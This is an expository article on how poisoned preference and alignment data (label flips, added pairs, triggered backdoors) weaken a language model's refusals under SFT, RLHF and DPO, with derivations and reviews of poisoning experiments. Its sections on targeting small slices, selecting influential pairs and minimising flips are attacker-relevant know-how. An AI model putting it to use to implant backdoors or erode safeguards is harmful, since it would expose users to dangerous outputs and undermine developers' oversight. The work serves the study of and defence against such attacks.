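# Effects of poisoned preference or alignment training data on model behaviour

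## How preference and alignment data shape a model's refusals

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of documents. This does not make the model reliably decline dangerous requests. Developers add that behaviour afterwards, in post-training (also called alignment training), using much smaller datasets of example answers and judgments about which of two answers is better. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what the trained model does. Because refusals depend on a small part of the post-training data, someone who corrupts a little of it may be able to weaken them.

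### One request through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help breaking into a neighbour's house. Three stages of training determine whether the model refuses.

The first uses demonstrations, each a prompt with one example answer for the model to imitate. For the burglary request the example answer is a short refusal. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the developer adjusts the model to make the demonstrated answers more probable, by minimising the loss

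$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the demonstrated answer, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model $\pi$ assigns to that answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset $D_{\text{SFT}}$. Most demonstrations are unrelated to safety. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned their models on 20,000 general instruction examples and 4,500 examples that taught refusal.

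A model's refusals depend on the mix of training data as well as on individual examples. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a recent recipe for safety training in many languages. Its developers deleted every general-purpose reply that opened with a refusal and added short harmless requests ("Write...", "Explain..."). Without those additions, short task requests would have appeared in the safety data almost only alongside refusals, and a model could have learned to refuse such requests from unpoisoned data.

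The second stage uses preference pairs, also called comparisons. Each pair consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the preferred one. For the burglary request, one answer refuses, the other explains how to force a window, and the refusal is labelled as preferred. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, the model itself generates the candidates for each harmful prompt, producing three answers plus a refusal forced by a system instruction.

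To turn such labels into a training signal, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on it too. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt $x$ it reads

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,a)}}{e^{r^*(x,a)} + e^{r^*(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,a) - r^*(x,b)\big)$$

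The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$. The function $r^*$ gives each answer a hidden quality score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, labellers choose each half the time. If a refusal scores two points higher than the other answer, labellers choose it about 88% of the time.

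Nobody observes $r^*$, so the developer trains a reward model $r_\phi$ (a second network, with adjustable parameters $\phi$) to estimate it from the labels. The reward-model loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $D$ is the preference dataset, $y_w$ the answer labelled as the winner and $y_l$ the loser. The loss falls as the winner's score rises above the loser's.

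In the third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates its own answers and the developer trains it to earn high scores from the reward model, often with an algorithm called PPO. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the model after SFT. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises that movement. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this sequence of demonstrations, comparisons and PPO to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. They prioritised helpfulness in training, even when a request might be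 harmful. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected separate comparisons for harmlessness at Anthropic.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution for any reward $r$:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\,\big/\,Z(x)$$

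with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. Let $h_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer above its value in the reference model. The loss is then

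$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model in training. Under DPO, then, a corrupted pair acts directly on the probabilities of its two answers. Under RLHF it first has to distort the reward model, and the distortion has to survive a round of reinforcement learning on answers that the model writes afresh. Some reinforcement learning uses rule-based scores in place of preferences, and Sanderson and colleagues point out that it leaves an attacker no preference labels to corrupt.

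### Kinds of corruption

The simplest corruption of a preference dataset is a label flip, which swaps the preferred and rejected answers in an existing pair. In the burglary example, the window-forcing instructions become $y_w$ and the refusal becomes $y_l$. An attacker may instead add new pairs, which allows more freedom because the attacker can choose the prompts and answers, whereas a flip can only reuse answers already in the dataset. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, analyse how many added pairs an attacker needs to impose a chosen behaviour. The SFT stage has no labels to flip, so the equivalent is a corrupted demonstration, which pairs the harmful request with a compliant answer for the model to imitate.

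Any of these can be triggered or untriggered. Untriggered poison is meant to change the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts. Triggered poison, or a backdoor, ties the change to a feature of the prompt called the trigger, and the model behaves normally without it. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also separates attacks by aim. Some degrade a model overall, and others produce one particular failure. A model's refusals can fail because it complies with harmful requests or because it over-refuses, which means declining safe requests that resemble unsafe ones.

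Most experiments report an attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the model shows the behaviour the poison was meant to produce. Sanderson and colleagues define it as

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr_{x\sim D_{\text{eval}}}\big[\pi_{\text{final}}(\mathcal{T}(x)) \in \mathcal{B}\big]$$

where $D_{\text{eval}}$ is a set of test prompts, $\mathcal{T}$ inserts the trigger, $\pi_{\text{final}}$ is the model at the end of training and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of forbidden behaviours. They inspected the answers by hand to decide which ones belonged in $\mathcal{B}$, and they ran the same test without the trigger. That second number is essential. A success rate of 60% means one thing if the model complies with 1% of the same requests when the trigger is absent, and something quite different if it complies with 50%.

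### Honest error and disagreement

Preference datasets contain many doubtful labels even when nobody has poisoned them. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with each other on 66.53% of safety judgments and 69.00% of helpfulness judgments. When they had to combine both criteria into a single preference, agreement fell to 61.65%. People choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Bai and colleagues found roughly 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers on about 320 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among their own labellers.

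The rate at which annotators disagree does not directly measure how often they are wrong. If every pair had one right answer and each annotator missed it independently with probability $p$, two annotators would disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the *Safe RLHF* safety figure would imply that $p$ is about 21%. This estimate is crude because many pairs have no single right answer, but it is far above the roughly 1% of deliberately poisoned data that many experiments use.

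Some of this disagreement comes from how researchers set the task. For the safety dataset *BeaverTails* (2023), workers at first judged safety and ranked the answers in one pass, and a large portion of the rankings had to be discarded. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Replacing people with AI labellers reduces disagreement but doesn't remove it. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), every pair of AI annotators gave conflicting labels to between 10% and 20% of BeaverTails samples. Inconsistent labels also don't always come from a small group of bad annotators who could be dismissed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that inconsistency in one dataset of harm judgments varied smoothly from person to person.

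Poisoning 1% of the data can matter even though ordinary noise is common, because scattered errors partly cancel. Some favour compliance where refusal was right, and others the reverse. An attacker's errors all favour the same behaviour, and the attacker can concentrate them on one subject or one trigger. But honest errors can cluster too. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, used a language model to classify features of prompts and answers, then computed preference labels from those features by fixed rules. On 200 test prompts, the language model failed eight times to produce a usable classification, and all eight failures were on harmful prompts about self-harm. Such a failure yields no label, which leaves a gap in the training data where refusals matter. A labeller that consistently misreads one type of request would do more damage,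 and its mistakes could resemble an attack on that subject.

Lyu and Rahmani also trained one model on the same 465 pairs with two sets of labels, which differed in how the language model had interpreted the prompts. The refusal rate on harmless prompts differed by 2.99 percentage points, with no detectable difference on toxic ones. The comparison is small and exploratory, but it kept the prompts and answers the same, so the labels account for the change.

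### What a dose of 1% means

The poisoned fraction, $\varepsilon$, is the share of training examples that someone has corrupted. Its meaning depends on which dataset is the denominator. Sanderson and colleagues measure SFT poison as a fraction of the refusal examples alone, so their 1% is 45 demonstrations, or 0.18% of all SFT examples. For the preference stages, they measure it as a fraction of all pairs.

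The gap widens as the safety share of the data shrinks. A hypothetical preference dataset of 50,000 pairs might have only 5,000 with harmful prompts. The preference data for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contain 378,301 pairs, and none of their sources has a safety label. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an exact-match count of 14,534 pairs that reuse a safety prompt from the SFT stage. The table shows both readings of "1%" for the SFT set of Sanderson and colleagues, the hypothetical dataset and the OLMo 2 pairs.

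| Dataset | Safety examples | 1% of the safety examples | 1% of the whole dataset, all aimed at safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT set of Sanderson and colleagues | 4,500 of 24,500 (18%) | 45, or 0.18% of the whole | 245, or 5.4% of the safety examples |
| Imagined preference dataset | 5,000 of 50,000 (10%) | 50, or 0.1% of the whole | 500, or 10% of the safety examples |
| OLMo 2 1B preference pairs | 14,534 of 378,301 (3.8%) | 145, or 0.04% of the whole | 3,783, or 26% of the safety examples |

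For OLMo 2, the two readings differ by a factor of 26. Doses from different training stages are also hard to add together, because the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. Sanderson and colleagues compare ways of splitting a "total budget" of 1.5%, and one option combines 0.5% of the refusal demonstrations (about 22 examples) with 1% of the preference pairs (about 420 of roughly 42,000).

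The poisoned fraction $\varepsilon$ also depends on whether the attacker replaces examples or adds them. Flipping $k$ of $n$ labels gives $\varepsilon = k/n$, while adding $m$ pairs to $n$ clean ones gives $\varepsilon = m/(n+m)$. The two fractions are nearly equal when few examples are poisoned, but the attackers have different powers. Contamination models in robust statistics formalize this difference.

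### Who can supply bad data

Annotators have the most direct access to preference data. *POISONBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of poisoning attacks, notes that preference learning relies heavily on crowdsourced judgments. Most of these judgments can come from a small group. At one point in Anthropic's 2022 project, roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the data. Each of them supplied about 4% of the dataset on average, which is more than the total share of poisoned data in many poisoning experiments.

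Developers may not know the people who produce their alignment data. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI. For BeaverTails, an outside vendor managed all 70 crowdworkers, and the researchers did not deal with them directly.

Concentration of this kind also breaks a common statistical assumption, that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from the same source and is unaffected by the others. Preference pairs often break this assumption even without an attacker. A typical conversation in Anthropic's data yielded about four comparisons. Labellers for InstructGPT ranked four to nine answers at a time, and each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as "very correlated". One careless or malicious ranking could corrupt every pair it produced.

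Users are another source when a company trains on their feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user responded positively after a prompt got the model to bypass its safeguards, which is known as a jailbreak. The user was probably just pleased with the result. In an experiment reported in *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a single ordinary account could change a model for everyone through upvotes and downvotes.

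Zhao and colleagues also list open datasets, web scraping and third-party vendors as entry points for poisoned data. An insider with permission to edit the training files would not need any of them.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of someone deliberately poisoning a deployed model's preference data. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because outsiders cannot inspect companies' private preference data, and backdoors are designed to be hard to notice.

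The nearest thing to a real case is Dolci, a widely used public preference dataset that made models less likely to refuse harmful requests, with no sign that anyone intended this. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) looked for concepts that appeared more often in Dolci's preferred answers than in its rejected ones, and found pairs whose labels favoured compliance with unsafe requests. It also compared Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters before and after DPO on Dolci. After DPO, the models complied with more harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. The comparison covers the whole dataset, so it does not show how much of the shift those particular pairs caused.

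## How one corrupted comparison moves the trained model

For a simplified kind of model, a short calculation gives the exact effect of corrupting a single pair. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied DPO on log-linear policies. In such a policy, each combination of prompt and answer has a fixed list of numbers, its features $\psi(x,y)$, and training changes only the weights $\theta$ on those features:

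$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\psi(x,y)\cdot\theta}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\psi(x,y')\cdot\theta}}$$

This resembles a language model with every layer frozen except the last.

### The shift from one flip

Training lowers the loss in small steps. Each step moves the model's parameters against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A corrupted label changes the model by changing this gradient.

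Let $\Delta\psi = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$ be the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected answer. In a log-linear policy the sums in the denominator cancel, so the DPO loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(z)$ with

$$z = \beta\,\Delta\psi\cdot(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ holds the reference model's weights. The gradient of this loss is $-\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\Delta\psi$. A label flip turns the loss into $-\log\sigma(-z)$, with gradient $+\beta\,\sigma(z)\,\Delta\psi$. Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, the difference between the two gradients is

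$$g_{\text{flipped}} - g_{\text{clean}} = \beta\,\Delta\psi$$

Flipping a preference label shifts the gradient by a vector that does not depend on the current weights, so the shift is the same at the start of training and at the end. The vector's length is $\beta$ times the length of the feature difference.

If training on the burglary pair from the previous section has already reached $z=3$, the model clearly favours the refusal. The correct label then contributes a gradient of only about $0.05\,\beta\,\|\Delta\psi\|$, because little remains to learn from it. A flipped label contributes about $0.95\,\beta\,\|\Delta\psi\|$ in the opposite direction. At $z=0$, each would contribute $0.5\,\beta\,\|\Delta\psi\|$. The two magnitudes have the same sum in both cases, but a flipped label has the most effect on a model that has already learned the right answer.

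### How shifts add up

The loss is a sum over pairs, so flipping $k$ labels adds $k$ of these vectors to the gradient. If all of them have length $B$ and point the same way, their sum has length $kB$. If they are at right angles to one another, it has length only $\sqrt{k}\,B$. Yang and colleagues use a bound that covers the cases in between. When no shift is longer than $B$ and no two have a cosine similarity above $\mu$, the length of the sum is at most

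$$B\sqrt{k + \mu\,k(k-1)}$$

For 100 flips, this gives $10B$ at $\mu=0$, $33B$ at $\mu=0.1$ and $100B$ at $\mu=1$, so even slight agreement in direction can more than triple the result.

The shifts from random flips only partly cancel, because each flipped label opposes the original. Flipping a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of all pairs shifts the gradient, on average, by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of $\beta\,\Delta\psi$ over the whole dataset. This weakens everything the model learns from consistent patterns in the labels, but only in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

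In a later paper, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, the same three researchers (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) measured the difference and used the constant shift to build defences. They trained log-linear policies on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped in one of three ways. They then computed each policy's KL divergence from a policy trained on the original labels. The divergence was 0.041 for random flips and 0.155 when they flipped the pairs with the longest shifts. It was 0.289, about seven times the random figure, when they chose flips to push the model towards the opposite of what the clean data taught.

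Only 42% of the flips in that last attack were among the 30% of pairs with the longest shifts, so its strength came largely from the direction of the shifts. In 35,256 pairs, the two answers had identical features, so a flip changed nothing.

A dose of 30% is a stress test. In smaller runs on 6,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, targeted flips of 5% produced a divergence of 0.015, against 0.120 at 30%. (These runs compared only two answers per prompt, so the figures are on a different scale from those above.)

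### Sixty flips among 50,000 pairs

Average divergence does not show what happens on a slice, a small, identifiable part of the prompts. In a hypothetical preference dataset of 50,000 pairs, 100 concern one kind of harmful request. Each of these pairs compares a refusal with a compliant answer, and its label favours the refusal. If an attacker flips 60 of these labels, or 0.12% of the dataset, 60 of the slice's 100 labels now favour the compliant answer.

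Suppose the model fits the slice separately from everything else and can only refuse or comply. Let $u$ be $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of refusal since the reference model. The DPO loss on the slice is

$$-40\log\sigma(u) - 60\log\sigma(-u)$$

and it is lowest where $\sigma(u) = 0.4$, which means $u=\log(40/60)$. At that point the 40 correct labels, each with weight 0.6, exactly balance the 60 flipped ones, each with weight 0.4. Dividing $u$ by $\beta$ gives the change in log-odds, so DPO multiplies the odds of refusal by

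$$\left(\frac{40}{60}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, the exponent is 10 and the factor is about 0.017. If the reference model refused 90% of the time, its odds of refusal were 9 to 1. Training lowers the odds to about 0.156 to 1, a refusal rate of 13.5%. Without the flips, the loss would have kept falling as refusal approached 100%.

The result depends sharply on the number of flips:

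| Labels flipped (of 100) | Share of all 50,000 pairs | Refusal rate at the DPO optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.08% | 99.8% |
| 45 | 0.09% | 98.5% |
| 50 | 0.10% | 90% |
| 55 | 0.11% | 54.7% |
| 60 | 0.12% | 13.5% |
| 65 | 0.13% | 1.8% |

A difference of twenty flipped labels, 0.04% of the dataset, moves the optimum from near-certain refusal to near-certain compliance. Randomly flipping 30% of the whole dataset would corrupt 15,000 labels but only about 30 in this slice, and the optimum would still be to refuse more than 99.9% of the time.

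The steepness comes from the exponent $1/\beta$. With $\beta=0.5$, the same 60 flips would leave refusal at 80%. A smaller $\beta$ reduces the constant shift, but it shrinks the clean gradients by the same factor, so it doesn't help the correct labels. It also lets the model move further from the reference before the effects of the correct and flipped labels balance.

Fitting the slice separately is a strong idealisation, because a real model uses the same parameters for all 50,000 pairs. Refusals on related subjects could keep the model refusing on this slice, and the flipped pairs could weaken refusals elsewhere. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a DPO update on one answer can affect semantically similar answers. Training also usually stops well short of the optimum. For both reasons, a real training run on such data could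 end up far from the 13.5% that minimises the loss.

### The fewest flips that reach a target

The constant shift also limits what a small number of flips can do. Suppose an attacker wants training to end at particular weights $\theta^\dagger$, and let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at those weights. Training settles where the gradient is zero, so the shifts from the flips have to cancel $g^\dagger$. Yang and colleagues scale the features so that no feature vector is longer than 1. A feature difference is then at most 2 long, and one flip can cancel at most $2\beta$. The number of flips $k$ must satisfy

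$$k \;\ge\; \frac{\|g^\dagger\| - \delta}{2\beta}$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's tolerance, the length of gradient that may remain uncancelled.

In the slice example, each of the 100 clean pairs contributes $0.6\,\beta\,\|\Delta\psi\|$ to the gradient at the target, for a total of $60\,\beta\,\|\Delta\psi\|$. If the refusal and the compliant answer are as far apart as the features allow, $\|\Delta\psi\|=2$ and the bound with zero tolerance is 60. If $\|\Delta\psi\|=1$, the bound drops to 30, although the attacker still needs 60 flips. The formula gives a valid lower bound, but the number of flips needed can be much higher, especially when the available shifts point in the wrong directions. Sometimes no set of flips reaches the target, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

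In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) started with an existing attack and calculated how many of its label flips were unnecessary. In a reward model with fixed features, flips affect the result only through a weighted sum of feature differences. When a dataset has many more pairs than the model has features, many sets of flips produce the same sum, and some are smaller than others. Adding features to the reward model can raise the minimum number of flips but never lower it.

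The experiments used DPO to train three older models: Phi-3.5-mini from 2024 and two sizes of Llama 2 from 2023. The original attack flipped 5% of the labels to make the models write longer answers. The reduced attack needed 8–13% fewer flips on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 73,907 pairs, and 20–30% fewer on Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 pairs. On a dataset of only 3,820 pairs, which had fewer training pairs than the models had features, it needed as many flips as the original.

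On Anthropic's data, the reduced attack used fewer bad labels but had a weaker effect. Phi-3.5-mini's answers grew by 27%, compared with 55% after the original attack, and the effect on both Llama models shrank too. The theory assumes that an attacker can adjust the probability of each label continuously, but real labels are binary. It also treats the model's features as fixed, but they change when DPO trains the whole model. Answer length is a much broader target than refusal on one subject. Still, the experiment shows that an attacker may need fewer bad labels than a known attack used.

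### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

Flipping a pair removes a correct comparison and adds a wrong one. An attacker who can only add pairs leaves every correct comparison in place and has to outnumber them all. In the slice example, the attacker would have to add 150 copies of flipped pairs to reach 40 to 60, because all 100 original pairs favouring refusal would remain. If the clean dataset had 200 pairs on the subject, it would take 300.

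Nika and colleagues analysed this growth for attackers who know the training setup and can construct a pair with any feature difference they like. Even then, each pair gives the attacker limited help. Let $x$ be the margin by which the target weights score an added pair's preferred answer above the other answer. In the reward-model case, the pair's pull towards the target is proportional to $x/(1+e^x)$, which never exceeds about 0.28. Past a certain point, a more extreme pair has less effect, because a model at the target already scores the preferred answer much higher and training on the pair changes it little.

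Each clean pair, meanwhile, may pull the other way. For RLHF on single-turn answers, they show that an attacker can succeed with at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2 + 2\,\bar n\,\|\omega^\dagger\|}{0.28} \right\rceil$$

added pairs. Here $\bar n$ is the number of clean pairs, $\omega^\dagger$ holds the weights of a reward model that produces the target policy, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Their corresponding bound for DPO also grows linearly with $\bar n$.

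These formulas give a sufficient number of pairs, which may be far more than an attacker needs. With 50,000 clean pairs and $\|\omega^\dagger\|=1$, the RLHF formula gives roughly 360,000 added pairs, seven times the size of the original dataset. If the clean data already favoured the target, the attacker would need none. Yang and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the number of pairs an attacker needs scales linearly with the original dataset, but the theorems don't establish that. The lower bound for DPO subtracts $\bar n$, so for a large clean dataset it can fall below zero, in which case it doesn't show that the attacker needs any pairs.

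The slice example suggests that the number of poisoned pairs an attacker must add grows with the number of clean pairs that bear on the same behaviour, rather than with the size of the whole dataset. A dataset could double in size without gaining any pairs about a rare subject or a secret trigger. This may partly explain why some experiments find that a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough.

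Nika and colleagues also compared DPO with RLHF and found that DPO requires more added pairs relative to RLHF as the target policy gets further from the reference model. This suggests that DPO stays closer to its reference under attack. The comparison uses the same DPO lower bound, so it is informative only when the target is distant or the clean dataset is small. It also depends on a penalty, again of strength $\lambda$, for moving the weights away from the reference. The standard DPO loss has no such term, and with $\lambda=0$ the guaranteed advantage disappears. The theorem therefore doesn't show which method is safer for a developer with hundreds of thousands of pairs.

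### When the features change during training

Full fine-tuning changes a language model's internal layers as well as its last one. For any policy with well-defined gradients, Yang and colleagues show that a label flip shifts the gradient by

$$\beta\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

This formula is also exact, but the vector now depends on the current parameters. Its length and direction can change during training, so two flips that reinforce each other early on may not do so later. The lower bound on the number of flips is also no longer as simple, because no fixed limit of $2\beta$ applies. Cancelling the gradient at a target no longer guarantees that training ends there, because a neural network's loss can have many low points.

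Flipping a comparison affects a reward model similarly. If the reward is linear in fixed features, the flip shifts the gradient by $\Delta\psi$, without the factor $\beta$. If the reward model is a full neural network, the shift varies during training. In both cases the developer then runs reinforcement learning, which this calculation does not cover.

In a preliminary test of a nonlinear policy, Yang and colleagues trained a network with eight hidden units on top of frozen features. Targeted flips of 30% of its 6,000 pairs still moved it substantially, to a KL divergence of 0.213 from the same network trained on clean labels. Gradient direction also matters in small language models. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), which includes experiments on Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, estimates a pair's influence from how closely its gradient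 difference aligns with those of the validation pairs. By that measure, a flipped pair does the most damage to behaviour on prompts whose gradients resemble its own.

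## Experiments with poisoned preference comparisons

The calculations so far assume either that a model's features are fixed or that the model learns one subject separately from everything else. Experiments on full language models make neither assumption. Since 2023, researchers have poisoned preference data at doses from 0.01% to 50% and trained models on it. Only some tested whether the models became more willing to answer harmful requests. Others counted mentions of a brand or scored helpfulness, and a dose that changes one of these behaviours may not affect refusal.

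### Backdoors in RLHF

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested whether a malicious annotator could plant a backdoor that makes a model comply with any harmful request. They used 42,537 harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic and two Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In a random share of the pairs, they added a trigger to the prompt and flipped the label to mark the more harmful answer as preferred.

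The reward model gave way quickly. The table shows how often it scored the less harmful answer higher on about 2,200 test pairs.

| Poisoned fraction of the pairs | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
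| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

With 0.5% of the preference pairs poisoned (212 pairs), the trigger reduced accuracy to below 50%. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the unpoisoned model's, even with 10% of the pairs poisoned.

Backdooring the language model took a higher proportion of poisoned data. After PPO with up to 4% of the pairs poisoned, the models still gave harmless answers to triggered prompts. The backdoor appeared at 5% in both model sizes and was stronger at 10%. The same trigger had no effect on models trained on clean data. Rando and Tramèr judged harmfulness on 224 test prompts with a reward model trained on clean data, so they report a fall in the average score rather than a compliance rate.

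On prompts without the trigger, the average harmlessness score did not fall, but it was a poor measure of how the models behaved, because an empty answer is harmless even when it is useless. In Rando and Tramèr's published sample answers, both models trained at 10% poisoning answered several untriggered harmful prompts with only an ellipsis. The models trained on clean data were not good conversationalists either, and sometimes replied "Sorry, what?"

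Either of two changes reduced the required poisoning rate to 3%. One was running a second pass of PPO over the data, although this produced a weaker backdoor than a single pass with 5% poisoned. The other was poisoning only conversations about murder, which produced a backdoor that worked well on that topic but spread little to others.

Rando and Tramèr also trained 7B models with SFT alone on the datasets where the attack had worked at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. These models did not acquire a backdoor that carried over to new subjects. In this setup, reinforcement learning seems to have made the attack harder to carry out but more general once it succeeded.

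### Why PPO needed more poison

An attacker who corrupts comparisons chooses the prompts and labels that the reward model learns from, but the language model generates its own answers during PPO. Training can reinforce a harmful answer only if the model produces one, which it will seldom do just after learning from mostly harmless demonstrations. The trigger also appears in only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the PPO prompts, and that assumes, as Rando and Tramèr did, that the developer uses the same prompts for the reward model and for PPO. With fresh prompts, the trigger might never appear in PPO. The KL penalty makes the attack harder still by keeping the model near its starting point.

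An experiment on brand mentions supports this account. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) used best-of-N, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the reward model picks the best of several sampled answers and the developer fine-tunes the language model on the chosen answers. The attack succeeded in every case where the model mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its samples before reinforcement learning. They concluded that an attacker who can corrupt only the reward model would probably fail if the language model rarely mentions the target.

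The reward signal was also weak at low doses. With 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, the 7B reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 57.5% of triggered pairs, not far above the 50% expected by chance. At larger doses, it scored the harmful answer higher more often and by a wider margin. However, the reward model's accuracy cannot fully explain when a backdoor appears, because it barely differed between 4% poison (30.4%) and 5% (28.2%), yet only the 5% dose produced a backdoor.

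Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF might resist poisoning because annotators disagree so often that it already has to tolerate noisy labels. This fits poorly with their own results, since the reward model learns directly from the labels and poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to corrupt it. The protection came from the later reinforcement learning stage, which does not use the labels.

### The 0.5% result for DPO

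DPO has no such stage, which might make it easier to poison. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated the triggered attack on the same Anthropic dataset, using DPO on three 7B models from 2023 and early 2024 (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma). They report that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough, compared with at least 4% for PPO.

The two figures are not directly comparable because Rando and Tramèr poisoned random pairs, while the 0.5% figure is for pairs selected for their influence on training. Selecting those pairs required a copy of the model already trained on the clean data. With random pairs, DPO needed 4–5% of the data to be poisoned, about as much as PPO. The table compares poisoning rates after five passes over the data. Each entry is the difference in harmfulness between answers with and without the trigger, again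 as scored by a reward model trained on clean data.

| Model | 0.5%, random | 0.5%, selected | 1%, selected | 4%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 |

Selecting which pairs to poison clearly made a large difference, because random poisoning at 0.5% did almost nothing. But on this measure, 0.5% of selected pairs did not match 4% of random ones in any of the three models. Matching it took about 1%, which makes selected pairs roughly four times as efficient rather than eight. The 0.5% claim fits best with a second measure, in which GPT-4 rated Llama 2's answers from 1 (declines) to 5 (complies fully). The model trained with 0.5% selected pairs scored 3.42, and the one trained with 4% random pairs scored 3.43. After only two passes over the data, 0.5% selected pairs produced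 a score of 2.09, hardly above the 1.99 for 0.5% random pairs.

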